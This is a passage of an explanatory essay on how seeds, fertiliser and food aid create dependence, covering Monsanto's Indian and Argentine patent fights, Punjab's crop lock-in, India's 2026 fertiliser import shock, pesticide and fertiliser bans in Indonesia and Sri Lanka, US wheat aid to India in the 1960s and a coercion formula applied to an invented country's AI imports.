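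Monsanto and Nuziveedu disagreed about whether a gene inside a plant is part of the plant. Indian law does not allow patents on plants, seeds or essentially biological methods of producing them. Monsanto argued that it had patented a man-made stretch of DNA that did not exist in nature. Nuziveedu's lawyers answered that the DNA was useless until someone put it into a plant, and that the plant then passed it on to its offspring. They said Monsanto could claim a share of the benefits under the 2001 plant variety law, but could not hold a patent.

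In March 2017 a judge of the Delhi High Court kept the licence in force until trial and ordered Nuziveedu to pay the fee the government allowed. In April 2018 two judges of the same court held that the law did not permit the patent. The Supreme Court overturned their decision in January 2019 because they had settled a complicated scientific question without hearing expert witnesses. It restored the 2017 order and sent the case back for trial.

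This saved Monsanto's patent from Nuziveedu's challenge for the time being, and news reports presented it as a victory for Monsanto. But Monsanto's lawyer had conceded the point that started the dispute, telling the court that he could not defend the cancellation of the licence at that stage and that the fee had to follow the government's price limits. He also said Monsanto did not intend to sue any Indian farmer. Nuziveedu kept access to the genes at a fraction of the old fee. The companies later settled, so the trial never resolved whether such a gene can be patented in India.

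The competition case also ended without a ruling on the fees, and both lawsuits were slower than price control. In 2019, investigators reportedly found that Monsanto's joint venture had abused its dominant position and charged fees unrelated to its costs (domain-b, *CCI probe finds market abuse by Monsanto arm in India*, 2019). The Delhi High Court held in July 2023 that the competition regulator had no power to investigate. The Supreme Court left that judgment in place in September 2025, noting that the original complainants had nothing further to say, according to the order published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

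### The cotton that Monsanto withheld

Lower fees also gave Monsanto less reason to bring its next product to India. In May 2016 the government published draft rules that would have capped the fee for a new gene at 10 per cent of the seed price and required the gene's owner to license it to any qualified Indian company. That July, Monsanto's Indian partner Mahyco withdrew its application to sell cotton that combined the Bt genes with tolerance to glyphosate. In its letter to the regulator, Mahyco objected to the compulsory licensing.

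Indian farmers planted glyphosate-tolerant cotton even though it was unapproved. *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) reports a field study that found unapproved varieties on 6.5 to 7.2 million acres in the 2025–26 season, between 24 and 30 per cent of India's cotton area. Weeding an acre by hand cost Rs 12,000 to 15,000, while spraying it with glyphosate cost Rs 750 to 850. Seed industry associations supported the study, and they have a reason to stress the size of the illegal trade because their members lose sales to it. But sales of legal Bollgard II fell by 22.3 per cent between 2022 and 2026, which fits the study's findings.

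After the withdrawal, Indian farmers could still buy this kind of cotton, though only from sellers who offered no quality check and no compensation if the crop failed. India's price controls had reduced what farmers paid for the existing technology, but the country had no approved domestic replacement for the technology Monsanto withheld.

### Argentina's soybean royalties

Soybeans pollinate themselves, so an Argentine farmer could save modified soybeans as easily as an Indian farmer could save wheat. Argentina approved Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybean in 1996. Monsanto had failed to patent the gene there, and Argentina's 1973 seed law allowed farmers to keep and sow seed for their own use. Many did, while others bought unlabelled bags from illegal traders. In 2004 Monsanto stopped selling soybean seed in the country.

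Monsanto then tried to collect its royalties from foreign buyers of the harvest. It did have a patent in Europe, and it sued importers of Argentine soy meal, including companies that had brought shipments into the Netherlands in 2005 and 2006. The Argentine government joined the Dutch case on the importers' side. In *Monsanto v Cefetra*, decided on 6 July 2010, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Monsanto. The patent protected the gene only where it performed its function, which was to help the living plant survive being sprayed with herbicide. The gene did nothing in soy meal, so Monsanto could not use the patent to block the imports.

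Argentine farmers and exporters had won the right to sell the crop in Europe without paying for the gene. But Monsanto's next soybean, the insect-resistant Intacta, went on sale in 2013 with patent protection in Argentina, and Monsanto had grain exporters test deliveries and charge farmers who had not paid. Farmers could still grow a good crop from saved seed, but the test would probably detect the gene if they tried to export it.

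Farmers objected, and in 2016 the Argentine agriculture ministry ruled that such tests needed its approval. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, announced in 2021 that it would stop selling Intacta soybeans in Argentina. Farmers could still grow the older glyphosate-tolerant soybeans from saved seed, but they lost the main foreign supplier of newer ones.

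## Why was it hard to give up the new way of farming?

An Indian wheat farmer in 1970 could replant saved seed and owed no company a royalty. Half a century later, most farmers in Punjab still grow wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and deeper wells than before. The inputs other than seed, and the government policies that paid for them, kept farmers growing these crops. Economists call this lock-in, which means that switching costs keep users with a technology they would not choose if they were starting again.

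### How Punjab became committed to two crops

In 1960–61 rice covered about 5 per cent of Punjab's cropped area and wheat about 27 per cent. By the early 2020s rice covered about 40 per cent and wheat about 45 per cent, counting land twice if it grows two crops a year. Punjab is fairly dry, and its people mostly eat wheat, so nearly all the rice leaves the state.

The seed was the first thing that made the new way of farming hard to give up. A farmer who stopped using fertiliser would have lost most of the benefit of the short varieties, and tall varieties planted in their place might still have fallen over in soil that held nitrogen from earlier crops.

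Fertilised rice also needs reliable water. PANJ Foundation's *Groundwater Governance in Punjab* (2024) counts 36 tube wells (drilled wells with pumps) per square kilometre of farmland. A farmer can't recover the cost of a well by planting crops that need no irrigation. The wells also lowered the water table, from less than 8 metres below ground in 1998 to more than 21, according to NDTV's *Punjab's Farmers Dig Deeper As Groundwater Levels Keep Falling*. Suction pumps at the surface can lift water only about 8 metres, so farmers had to buy submersible pumps and drill deeper. Wheat and rice were the safest way to pay off this second, larger investment.

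Wheat and rice were safe to grow because the government guaranteed a buyer. The Food Corporation of India, founded in 1965, and state agencies buy both crops at an announced minimum price, and in Punjab they buy most of what farmers bring to market. The government also announces minimum prices for maize and pulses but buys far less of them. A farmer who switched to those crops would give up a fairly certain income for an uncertain one. The government also came to rely on Punjab. According to The Tribune, a member of parliament said the state supplied 47 per cent of the wheat and 21 per cent of the rice in the national grain pool.

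Punjab has given farmers free electricity since 1997, except for a break in the early 2000s. The state's 2025–26 budget set aside about 100 billion rupees for this, or roughly 24,000 rupees per hectare of farmland. An extra hour of pumping costs the farmer nothing, so growing rice costs the farmer much less than it costs the state as a whole.

Public research mostly improved the crops farmers already grew. Punjab Agricultural University's rice variety PR 126 ripens about a month sooner than Pusa 44, a popular older variety, and so needs less irrigation. But it also makes rice more attractive relative to crops that breeders have worked on less. A 2009 state law also reduced pumping, by making farmers wait until June to transplant rice, after the hottest and driest weeks. But the later harvest left them little time before sowing wheat, and many cleared their fields by burning the straw.

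The loss of older varieties and skills probably mattered less. A Punjabi farmer who wants to stop growing rice can buy seed for maize or pulses today, but will have a harder time finding a dependable buyer for the crop. Older varieties are still difficult to bring back, because when a village stops planting a variety, it also stops saving the seed. Gene banks keep samples, but growers must multiply a small packet over several seasons before they can sow a field, and the packet comes without the knowledge of when to plant the variety or how to store the grain.

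Officials have known about the problem since at least 1986, when a committee under the economist S.S. Johl advised Punjab to move a fifth of its wheat and rice land to other crops. The state's rice area has since grown from about 1.7 million hectares to more than 3 million.

The Central Ground Water Board has put Punjab's yearly pumping at 164 per cent of the groundwater available for use each year. The figure fell to 156 per cent in its 2025 assessment and to 152 per cent in the latest one. Down To Earth describes the latest figure as a slight improvement, which may be generous, because total pumping was 26.3 billion cubic metres in both assessments. The percentage fell from 156 to 152 only because officials raised their estimate of the available water from 16.8 to 17.3 billion cubic metres, possibly because more canal water was seeping into the ground. Irrigation still accounts for 95 per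 cent of the pumping.

### India's dependence on imported fertiliser

Indian farmers used 8 kilograms of fertiliser for each tonne of food in 1965 and 44 kilograms in 1980, according to Stone's article in The India Forum. Borlaug's figure was 20 to 25 kilograms of extra wheat per kilogram of nitrogen. At that rate, 44 kilograms would account for almost the entire tonne, yet much of India's grain would have grown without any fertiliser. Ordinary farmers were evidently getting far less grain from each kilogram than Borlaug's figure implied, although some of the fertiliser was phosphate or potash rather than nitrogen, and some probably went on other crops.

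India's fertiliser use kept growing faster than its domestic production. Juneja, Nand and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring India's Fertiliser Security amid Rising Geopolitical Risks*, report that imports met about 13 per cent of demand for plant nutrients in 2000–01 and 28 per cent in 2024–25. NDTV's *India's Fertiliser Import Dependence Rises. Should Farmers Be Worried?* reports a different government measure of import dependence, which rose from 24.4 per cent in 2024–25 to 34.5 per cent in 2025–26. Most of that increase came from urea, the main nitrogen fertiliser. The table shows Juneja and colleagues' figures in millions of tonnes.

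| Urea | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 30.6 | 29.3 |
| Imports | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| Consumption | 38.8 | 39.6 |

In 2024–25 India used about 2.5 million tonnes more urea than it produced and imported combined, so it must have drawn on stocks. Imports that year therefore understated the country's need, and part of the later increase in imports replaced urea that had come from stocks.

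Even 34.5 per cent leaves out the imported materials in Indian-made fertiliser. Factories make urea from natural gas, and about 85 per cent of the gas that Indian fertiliser plants use comes from abroad. When Juneja and colleagues added gas, phosphate rock, sulphur and other raw materials, they found that imports made up 68.6 per cent of the value of India's fertiliser supply in 2024–25. (They acknowledge help from the Fertiliser Association of India, the industry's trade body, which would benefit from some of the tax cuts on gas that they recommend.)

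A war involving the United States, Israel and Iran disrupted this supply in 2026 by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. About 70 per cent of India's urea imports come from Oman, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Down To Earth's *Forever dependent on fertiliser*. Argus Media, which tracks commodity prices, estimated that the closure cut off a million tonnes of urea exports a month, a fifth of the world's seaborne urea trade. The world price rose from about $482 a tonne in late February to $795 in early April, and India then agreed to buy 2.5 million tonnes at $935 to $959 a tonne. Gas prices in Asia also more than doubled for a time, so India could not avoid the higher costs by making its own urea.

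India did not run out of urea, and between 1 April and 19 July it had 16.4 million tonnes available against an estimated requirement of 10.9 million, according to government figures in IANS's *Fertiliser supplies adequate for Kharif as govt pursues diversification* (2026). Even so, cooperatives in some important farming states were taking steps to ration fertiliser in August, according to *India's fertilizer squeeze forces rethink of legacy of overuse amid war* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard. Supplies were recovering by then, and offers in that month's import tender were 12 per cent below the June price, according to Business Standard's *India urea offers fall 12% as fertiliser supplies recover from war shock* (2026).

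The government bore most of the cost because it kept the price low for farmers. It had budgeted 1.71 trillion rupees for fertiliser subsidies in 2026–27, but in November the Fertiliser Association of India expected the bill to reach 2.5 trillion, 46 per cent more, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fertiliser Subsidy Likely To Rise 46% To Rs 2.5 Lakh Crore* (2026). Farmers have little reason to use less urea in a crisis if they pay the same price for it, and Bloomberg found few who were eager to change.

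### Foreign suppliers and domestic policy

*House panel on fertiliser calls for plan* (Business Standard, 2026) reports a parliamentary committee's conclusion that the crisis had shown India was vulnerable to interrupted imports and had no permanent emergency plan. That is true, but India itself, not its foreign suppliers, set the price that its farmers pay for urea. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, India began in 1977 to guarantee manufacturers a return while holding down the price to farmers. By 2025 the subsidy covered 80 to 85 per cent of the cost of urea, about 45 per cent for phosphate and only 5 per cent for potash. Potash, which once cost farmers about the same as urea, now costs nearly five times as much.

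Farmers responded by using a lot of nitrogen and too little of the other nutrients. This wastes nitrogen, because a crop short of potash can't make full use of it. Smugglers and factories also take some of the cheap urea. If India had used 26 per cent less urea in 2025–26, it would not have needed to import any finished urea. Nobody has shown that India could cut that much without losing grain, and its urea plants would still need foreign gas, but the low domestic price has clearly made India import more.

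One way to separate the foreign and domestic causes is to imagine that India had enough gas, phosphate and potash of its own.

| What keeps farmers with the method | Who could change it | Would it remain if India had its own raw materials? |
|---|---|---|
| Short varieties that need nitrogen | Plant breeders, over many years | Yes |
| Guaranteed purchase of wheat and rice | Central government | Yes |
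| Free electricity for pumping | Punjab's government | Yes |
| Low urea price | Central government | Yes, but it would use less foreign currency |
| Imported gas, phosphate and potash | Exporting countries and shippers, or India by finding substitutes | No |

Punjab's farmers would therefore still be growing rice over a falling water table. India's reliance on foreign supplies determines how badly a distant war can hurt it, but the method is hard to give up mostly because of Indian policy.

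India also has alternatives for many foreign fertilisers, though they may cost more. The fertiliser minister said in July 2026 that China had reportedly withheld speciality fertilisers, and that Indian companies had turned to suppliers in Belgium, Egypt, Germany, Morocco and the United States, according to Free Press Journal's *India Boosts Fertiliser Supply With Urea, DAP Imports Amid Global Disruptions* (2026). Building more urea plants is a limited remedy, because a plant that burns imported gas replaces one import with another. A committee of parliament wants the government to consider reviving three closed state plants, The Pioneer's *Govt asked to revive State-owned urea plants* (2026) reports. The committee also suggested studying coal for one of them.

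A domestic cause can be hard to remove. Indian farmers, for example, have more influence over their government's policy than any foreign fertiliser company does. In 2020 the government passed laws to loosen the regulation of farm markets. Farmers, led by those from Punjab, feared that it would end guaranteed crop purchases next, and they camped outside Delhi for a year until it repealed the laws.

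### Why farmers may keep a worse method

Subsidies explain much of Punjab's lock-in, but a method can also persist without them. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) examines why farmers kept relying on chemical pesticides although many experts thought integrated pest management was better. Integrated pest management means monitoring the insects in a field, protecting the pests' predators, and spraying only when the likely damage justifies it.

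Their explanation is increasing returns to adoption: a method becomes more useful as more people use it. An early lead can then drive out every alternative, including a better one. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of events as well as on the merits of the methods. A simple version of the argument gives the value of a method to one farmer as

V = b + r × s

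where b is its value when no neighbour uses it, s is the share of neighbours who do and r is the strength of the feedback. Suppose b is 5 for spraying and 6 for integrated pest management, and r is 4 for both. If everyone sprays, spraying is worth 9 to each farmer, and a farmer who switches alone gets only 6. If everyone switched, each would get 10. Nobody gains by going first, although all would gain by going together. With these invented numbers, the rest would follow once three-eighths of the neighbours had changed.

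Real farms have several such feedbacks. Spray drifts, and insects move between fields, so a neighbour's insecticide can kill the predators a farmer is trying to protect. Advisers and shops know most about the method that most of their customers use. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* (2000) adds that chemical companies pay to promote their products, whereas no company earns much from teaching farmers to count the spiders that eat pests. The alternative therefore needs public money.

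Using pesticides can also make farmers need more of them. The National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) describes pests that develop resistance, and others that become a problem only because chemicals have upset natural controls. A farmer who stops spraying at that point faces more insects and fewer predators than before the first spray, and will probably lose some of the crop while the predators recover.

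This argument for lock-in works only if the rejected method is better. Farmers may have good reasons for spraying if, for example, integrated pest management takes too much time. Indonesia tested integrated pest management on millions of rice farms.

### Indonesia's retreat from insecticides

The brown planthopper is a small insect that sucks sap from rice. It devastated Indonesian crops in the 1970s, when farmers were planting new varieties and using insecticides that the government heavily subsidised. Breeders then developed resistant varieties such as IR36, but the insect adapted. By 1986, two years after Indonesia first grew enough rice for itself, another large outbreak was threatening Java.

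Research at IRRI and in Indonesia suggested that the spraying was making the planthopper problem worse. Planthoppers lay their eggs inside the rice plant, where many insecticides do not reach them. The spray killed spiders and other predators, so few were left to eat the planthoppers that hatched afterward.

In November 1986 President Suharto issued a decree that banned 57 insecticide products from use on rice and made integrated pest management national policy. Farmers could still use a few narrower chemicals that spared more of the predators. By January 1989 the government had also phased out the pesticide subsidy, which had covered about 80 per cent of the price, saving more than $100 million a year. From 1989 it trained farmers in field schools, with help from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. About 25 farmers met every week for a season to inspect plots, identify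 insects and decide whether to spray. Roughly a million had attended by the end of the 1990s.

Insecticide use on rice fell by more than half within a few years, according to most estimates, though many of these estimates came from people involved in the programme. Output of unmilled rice rose from about 40 million tonnes in 1986 to about 45 million in 1990. This increase is hard to reconcile with the fear that rice would fail without the chemicals, and it supports Cowan and Gunby's view that farmers had been stuck with an inferior method. It doesn't prove that spraying less raised yields, because farmers were also using more fertiliser and better seed.

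Most of the fall in spraying came before most farmers had any training, so the ban and the higher price probably did more to reduce it than the schools. The economists Feder, Murgai and Quizon followed Javanese farm households from 1991 to 1999 and found that the schools had no significant effect on yields or pesticide use, for graduates or their neighbours. Pesticide use had already fallen by then, which left less for training to reduce. The ban also got almost everyone to change at the same time, so farmers didn't have to settle who should go first.

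The change did not last everywhere. Public support for the programme ended around 1999, pesticide sellers multiplied, and serious planthopper outbreaks returned around 2010. Indonesia had also changed only one part of the input package, and its farmers kept the short varieties, irrigation and subsidised fertiliser throughout.

### Sri Lanka's sudden ban

Gotabaya Rajapaksa won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2019 after promising to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In late April 2021 his government instead announced that it would ban imports of chemical fertilisers and pesticides from May. Rajapaksa said these chemicals harmed people's health. The country was also running short of foreign currency, and the ban was expected to save several hundred million dollars a year.

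Sri Lanka made almost no nitrogen fertiliser, and rice farmers had been getting theirs free or at a very low price. The farmers had no time to produce a substitute. A good rice crop might need 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Compost is often only 1 to 2 per cent nitrogen, so a farmer would have to find, carry and spread 5 to 10 tonnes of it on every hectare, and more in the first years because compost releases its nitrogen slowly. The government tried to import organic fertiliser from China, but Sri Lankan scientists found harmful bacteria in samples and the authorities turned the ship away. Sri Lanka paid the Chinese company nearly $7 million to settle the dispute.

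The government lifted the ban in November 2021, after about seven months. By then farmers were already planting the main rice crop, and world fertiliser prices had soared. That crop came to about 1.9 million tonnes, down from 3.1 million in the same season a year earlier. Rice output for 2022 was 34 per cent lower than in 2021, and tea production fell by 16 per cent.

The ban caused only part of the loss. In April 2022 Sri Lanka stopped paying its foreign debts, and shortages of fuel and foreign currency hurt farming for the rest of the year. The main season's rice crop is better evidence of the ban's effect than the annual totals, because farmers had harvested most of it before the default. But expensive fertiliser and the existing currency shortage must account for part of that season's loss too.

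Indonesia's 1986 decree was abrupt, like Sri Lanka's ban, although it is often held up as the gradual alternative. The more important difference was in what farmers lost. The chemicals Indonesian farmers gave up had been killing the planthopper's natural enemies, which then returned to the fields at no cost. Sri Lankan farmers lost a nutrient that their rice varieties needed, and they had no replacement ready. A slower ban would have given them time to build up compost and try other varieties, although it might still have lowered the harvest.

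Sri Lanka had banned imported fertiliser partly to save foreign currency. In June 2022 it borrowed $55 million from India, itself a large importer, to buy urea.

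## How does a supplier turn dependence into bargaining power?

A government that can stop the supply of something another country badly needs can ask for favours in return for continuing it, such as money, a change of policy or silence about a war. How much it can get depends mainly on how much the buyer would lose without the supply and how easily the buyer could replace it.

The economist Albert Hirschman set out this argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945. He accepted that trade usually benefits both sides, but pointed out that one side often needs it more. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 2 per cent of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stopped, the small country would have much more trouble finding new buyers than its neighbour would have finding new suppliers. The small country's government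 therefore has good reason to keep its neighbour happy, even without a threat.

According to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which had organised its economy between the wars to gain as much leverage over its neighbours as possible. He thought small countries should avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power, and he devised an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was. Competition authorities now use a version of it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

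A supplier's bargaining power grows with the benefit the buyer gets from the trade, because the buyer would lose that benefit if the supplier left. India gained a great deal from American wheat in the 1960s, and President Lyndon Johnson tried to use that dependence as leverage.

### American wheat in small instalments

The United States sold India wheat under Public Law 480, a 1954 law that let poor countries pay in their own currency. India was short of dollars, so it could not easily have bought the same amount from Canada or Australia. The law also helped American farmers. *Transplanting the Great Society* (Manela, 2010), a review of Kristin Ahlberg's history of the programme, describes how food aid began as a way to get rid of surplus crops and became a tool of foreign policy by the mid-1960s.

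When the United States had more wheat than it could sell, stopping shipments to India would have hurt both countries. By late 1966 the American surplus was gone and drought had ruined two Indian harvests in a row, so India needed the trade much more than the United States did.

Lester Brown, then an analyst at the US Department of Agriculture, was in Delhi when the first of these harvests failed. In The Globalist's *U.S.-India* (2014), an extract from his memoirs, he recalls that India had expected to need 95 million tonnes of grain but harvested only 77 million. It then imported about 10 million tonnes in a single year. Bengal Gazette's *How U.S. Foreign Policy Forever Changed the Bengali Diet* (2026) puts American wheat shipments during the 1966–67 shortage at 8.1 million tonnes. These figures may cover slightly different periods, but they suggest that the United States supplied roughly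 four-fifths of India's imports. Indian farmers still grew almost nine-tenths of the country's grain, but the imports mattered so much because the government used them to stock ration shops, especially in the cities.

Earlier food agreements had usually lasted a year or more, but the one India signed in July 1965 covered only sixty days. In September the American ambassador, Chester Bowles, warned President Johnson that the last authorised shipments would leave by the end of October and rumours of a delay were already causing hoarding. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the White House*, he predicted food riots and greater Soviet influence if the wheat stopped. Bowles wanted a fifteen-month agreement. Johnson kept approving small amounts instead, a practice that became known as the "short tether".

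Sending food aid in instalments probably made Johnson's threat to withhold it more believable. He was not willing to let millions of Indians starve, and in December 1965 he ordered his officials to plan a rescue with all the resources of the US government, so a threat to end food aid altogether would have been hard to believe. But he could repeatedly delay the next few shiploads by several weeks without causing a famine.

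### What Washington and the World Bank asked for

Johnson thought India was neglecting its farms to build heavy industry and counting on America to cover the food shortfall. On 17 November 1965 his national security adviser described a policy of tying food aid to a country's efforts to improve its own farming, in the *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Later that month the US agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, met India's food and agriculture minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, in Rome. Johnson had assigned Freeman to draft an agreement between the two countries, and Freeman passed the job to Brown, according to The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine*.

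Brown drafted the three-page agreement in a day. It required India to replace the price ceilings that kept grain cheap for city people with a guaranteed minimum price for farmers. India also had to increase its fertiliser supply quickly, with private companies taking over much of the production from the state, and spread the short Mexican wheats faster. In return, the United States would send large amounts of food.

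Fertiliser was the hardest of these to settle. In a discussion with Subramaniam, Bernard Bell of the World Bank suggested that India's fertiliser targets were too low, because growing more food would cost less than buying it (LBJ Library, 2025). Subramaniam said the government had to hold a majority in any public-sector plant, but that he didn't insist on public ownership and private investors could finance the plants. In December, Johnson told Subramaniam that he had authorised a $50 million fertiliser loan, according to a record published with Handley's *Memorandum of Conversation*. At that meeting, Johnson denied wanting to discipline or dominate anyone, and said the United States could help more if India kept its new farm programme going.

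The World Bank, which chaired the group of governments that lent to India, also wanted a cheaper rupee. A mission led by Bell had recommended devaluation in 1965, and the US government supported it. In June 1966 India changed the exchange rate from 4.76 to 7.50 rupees to the dollar. The devaluation conflicted with the farm programme because it raised the rupee cost of imported fertiliser by 58 per cent, an increase farmers would face unless the government absorbed it.

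India did not get the support it expected in return. The Indian economist I.G. Patel recalled that people saw the lenders' 1967 meeting as a "betrayal" of their promises, according to Akita (2017), *補遺・1960年代の米印経済関係*, a study of economic relations between the United States and India. The journalist Nikhil Chakravartty was angrier at his own government, and argued in a 1967 Mainstream Weekly article that India had invited more pressure by giving in and devaluing the rupee. He was a fierce critic of American policy, so his article is better evidence of how Indians resented the devaluation than of what the lenders had demanded.

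It is less clear whether Johnson ever made silence about Vietnam a condition of food aid. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who took office in January 1966, had criticised American policy there. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a telephone call in November 1966 in which Johnson asked what the United States would get in return for its food. He complained that Gandhi joined other leaders in attacking him and said the least she could do was "quit kicking us". He did not mention Vietnam in the quoted passage. When he released 900,000 tonnes of grain in December, *Time* mentioned reports that he had delayed it because he was annoyed by her Vietnam speeches.

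### What India conceded and what it had already planned

By the time Freeman and Subramaniam met in Rome, India had begun much of what the agreement required. Bowles's September telegram mentions a recent message in which Indian farm officials told Freeman they were determined to make the country self-sufficient in grain by 1971. They may have written it to please Washington, since the sixty-day agreement was running out. But India had set up a state grain-buying agency in January 1965, months before the first short agreement, and had been testing Mexican wheat since 1963.

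| Request | What India did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Put farming first | Raised the central farm budget from 2.19 billion rupees to 2.93 billion for 1966–67 | Officials wanted self-sufficiency by 1971 |
| Guarantee farmers a minimum price | Moved towards higher, guaranteed prices | Had set up a grain-buying agency |
| Spread Mexican wheat | Bought 18,000 tonnes of seed in 1966 | Trials from 1963 and small imports in 1965 |
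| Let private companies make more fertiliser | Agreed, but moved slowly in Johnson's view | Had relied heavily on state factories |
| Devalue the rupee | Devalued in June 1966 | Its finance minister until the end of 1965 had opposed this |
| Criticise the United States less | Made no lasting change | Already critical of the war |

The budget figures, from an official American account in the LBJ Library (2025), show a rise of 34 per cent before adjusting for inflation. In December 1965, Subramaniam publicly promised self-sufficiency by 1971, with the cabinet's support. Time reported that India would spend $11 billion on fertiliser, machinery, irrigation and better seed, and hoped to raise farm output by nearly half. According to the American Presidency Project, Freeman later told reporters that the programme was already part of India's economic plan and its allocation of foreign currency.

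Devaluation is the clearest case of a concession India would probably not have made at that time without foreign pressure. The fertiliser terms may be another, though a minister who wanted more fertiliser and had little public money had his own reasons to accept private investment.

### Did the pressure work?

Brown thinks the short tether worked. He recalls that the grain ships stopped several times because India had not kept its promises, and sailed again only once it had. He also credits the new strategy with doubling India's wheat harvest in seven years. But Brown wrote the agreement, so he was judging his own work, and the new wheat would probably have raised harvests without the threats. Ahlberg also argues that the short tether promoted the Green Revolution in India. Manela calls this plausible but unproven, because Ahlberg relied mainly on American government documents, which can't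 show why Indian ministers acted as they did. He accepts her conclusion that the tether was largely futile in foreign policy.

In *The Hungry World*, the historian Nick Cullather questions the usual story more deeply. According to a review in *Books and Culture*, he doubts that India had a famine at all and argues that American analysts imposed the label on incredulous Indian officials. In an *H-Diplo Roundtable Review* discussion of the book (Simpson, Foster and colleagues, 2011), the historian Emily Rosenberg describes famine as a story that planners in both governments used to overcome opponents at home. If so, Subramaniam was partly on Johnson's side. He wanted to spend more on farming, and could tell doubtful colleagues that the wheat depended on it.

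The events of late 1966 also make it hard to see the tether as simply a way of getting India to improve its farms. In October, Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that despite some gaps, the Indians had mostly made the right decisions, and that he would feel more comfortable if the United States approved the next shipments. Johnson ticked the option to hold off. *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* called India's progress an "unprecedented revolution" that was well ahead of the embassy's expectations. Johnson distrusted Ambassador Bowles, whom he called the ambassador from India, but the embassy could also quote William Gaud, the head of the US aid agency, who thought India's performance "incomparably better" than in any earlier year.

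Freeman's memo in November listed India's failures on investment and fertiliser, but still recommended sending more grain. Johnson replied that it contained the best arguments he had ever seen for refusing. His party had just lost seats in Congress, American grain stocks were low and he was worried about the budget. These were reasons to send less wheat whatever India did, and they weakened the bargain because a government has less reason to make concessions if it expects the supplier to hold back anyway.

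American demands kept changing. In 1967 Congress wanted other countries to match American aid. Rostow told Johnson that his advisers were having trouble defining "matching" but thought there was enough of it to justify another million tonnes. For early 1968, according to Rostow, the United States wanted India to abolish the zones that restricted the movement of grain between states. In October 1967 Rostow suggested making the food talks depend on the outcome of a dispute about aircraft, and withholding dollar aid until India satisfied the United States.

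The pressure most likely sped up farm policies that Subramaniam and his officials already wanted, and helped them win money for those policies. It had much less effect on foreign policy, where Gandhi had little to gain by agreeing. Nobody can say how much sooner the farm policies came, because India never faced the same drought without the tether.

The pressure also gave Indian politicians another reason to stop needing American wheat. Indian planners had long aimed for self-sufficiency, but Rostow reported that the American deals had now become a major issue in India's election campaign, with Gandhi's opponents accusing her of selling the country's dignity. After the election in early 1967, her new agriculture minister, Jagjivan Ram, repeated the 1971 pledge. This was partly what Johnson had asked for, since he wanted India to grow more of its own food, but it also meant that no later president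 would have the same hold over India's grain supply.

### A formula for the power to cut off supply

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, propose a measure of how much a country would lose if a supplier left, which Hirschman's index of trade concentration doesn't show. They define a dominant country's power over another as the fall in profits that the other country's producers would suffer if they lost everything the dominant country controls. This is the most the dominant country could demand from them, since they would do better to refuse any demand that reduced their profits by more.

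In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

Power = β/(1 − β) × Σ [ S × 1/(1 − ς) × log(1 − R + R × (1 − ω)^((ς − 1)/(σ − 1))) ]

The last column below gives illustrative values for an invented country that buys most of its AI from abroad.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| β | Returns to scale. Below 1, doubling every input less than doubles output | 0.8 |
| Σ | Add up the results for each sector | Only AI supply stops, so the others add zero |
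| S | The sector's share of producers' spending on inputs | 2% |
| R | The foreign share of spending in that sector | 90% |
| ω | The share of that foreign part that the dominant country controls | 95%, 85% or 50% |
| σ | How easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another | 3 |
| ς | How easily buyers can replace foreign supplies with domestic ones | 1.5 |
| log | Natural logarithm | |

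The symbols σ and ς are elasticities of substitution. If σ is 3 and one foreign supplier's price rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, purchases from the first supplier fall by about 3 per cent relative to purchases from the second. A low elasticity means that the alternatives are poor. In this example, a domestic AI model is a worse substitute for a foreign model than another foreign model is.

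Suppose the dominant country controls 95 per cent of the foreign AI and cuts it off. Producers still have the other 5 per cent of foreign suppliers and the domestic ones. Even if none of those raises its prices, producers have lost most of their choice and must make do with products that suit them less well. Economists express this as a rise in the effective price of foreign AI:

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)) = (1/0.05)^(1/2) = 4.47

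Foreign AI has in effect become about four and a half times as expensive. Producers use more domestic AI instead, so the effective price of all AI rises to only 3.62 times its earlier level. Since AI is only 2 per cent of their spending, their total input costs rise by about 2.6 per cent. They then produce less, and their profits fall by β/(1 − β) times the rise in costs. With β at 0.8, that multiple is 4, so profits fall by 10.3 log points, or 9.8 per cent.

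| Share of foreign AI cut off | Effective price of foreign AI | Effective price of all AI | Loss of producers' profits | Loss of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 times | 1.36 times | 2.5 log points | 0.5% |
| 85% | 2.58 times | 2.30 times | 6.6 log points | 1.3% |
| 95% | 4.47 times | 3.62 times | 10.3 log points | 2.0% |

The loss of national income is far smaller because profits are only part of income. In the simplest version of the model, profits make up 1 − β of income, or a fifth. The rest goes to workers and other domestic factors of production, whose earnings the dominant country can't reduce. A loss of 2 per cent of national income would still be serious, since it is more than this country's whole AI bill of 1.6 per cent.

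### Why the last few suppliers matter so much

A supplier's power rises steeply near full control because the buyer's loss depends on how much supply is left. An increase in the dominant country's share from 50 to 60 per cent shrinks the remaining foreign supply by a fifth, while an increase from 85 to 95 per cent shrinks it by two-thirds. At 99 per cent, the loss of profits in the AI example would be 15.3 log points, one and a half times the loss at 95 per cent.

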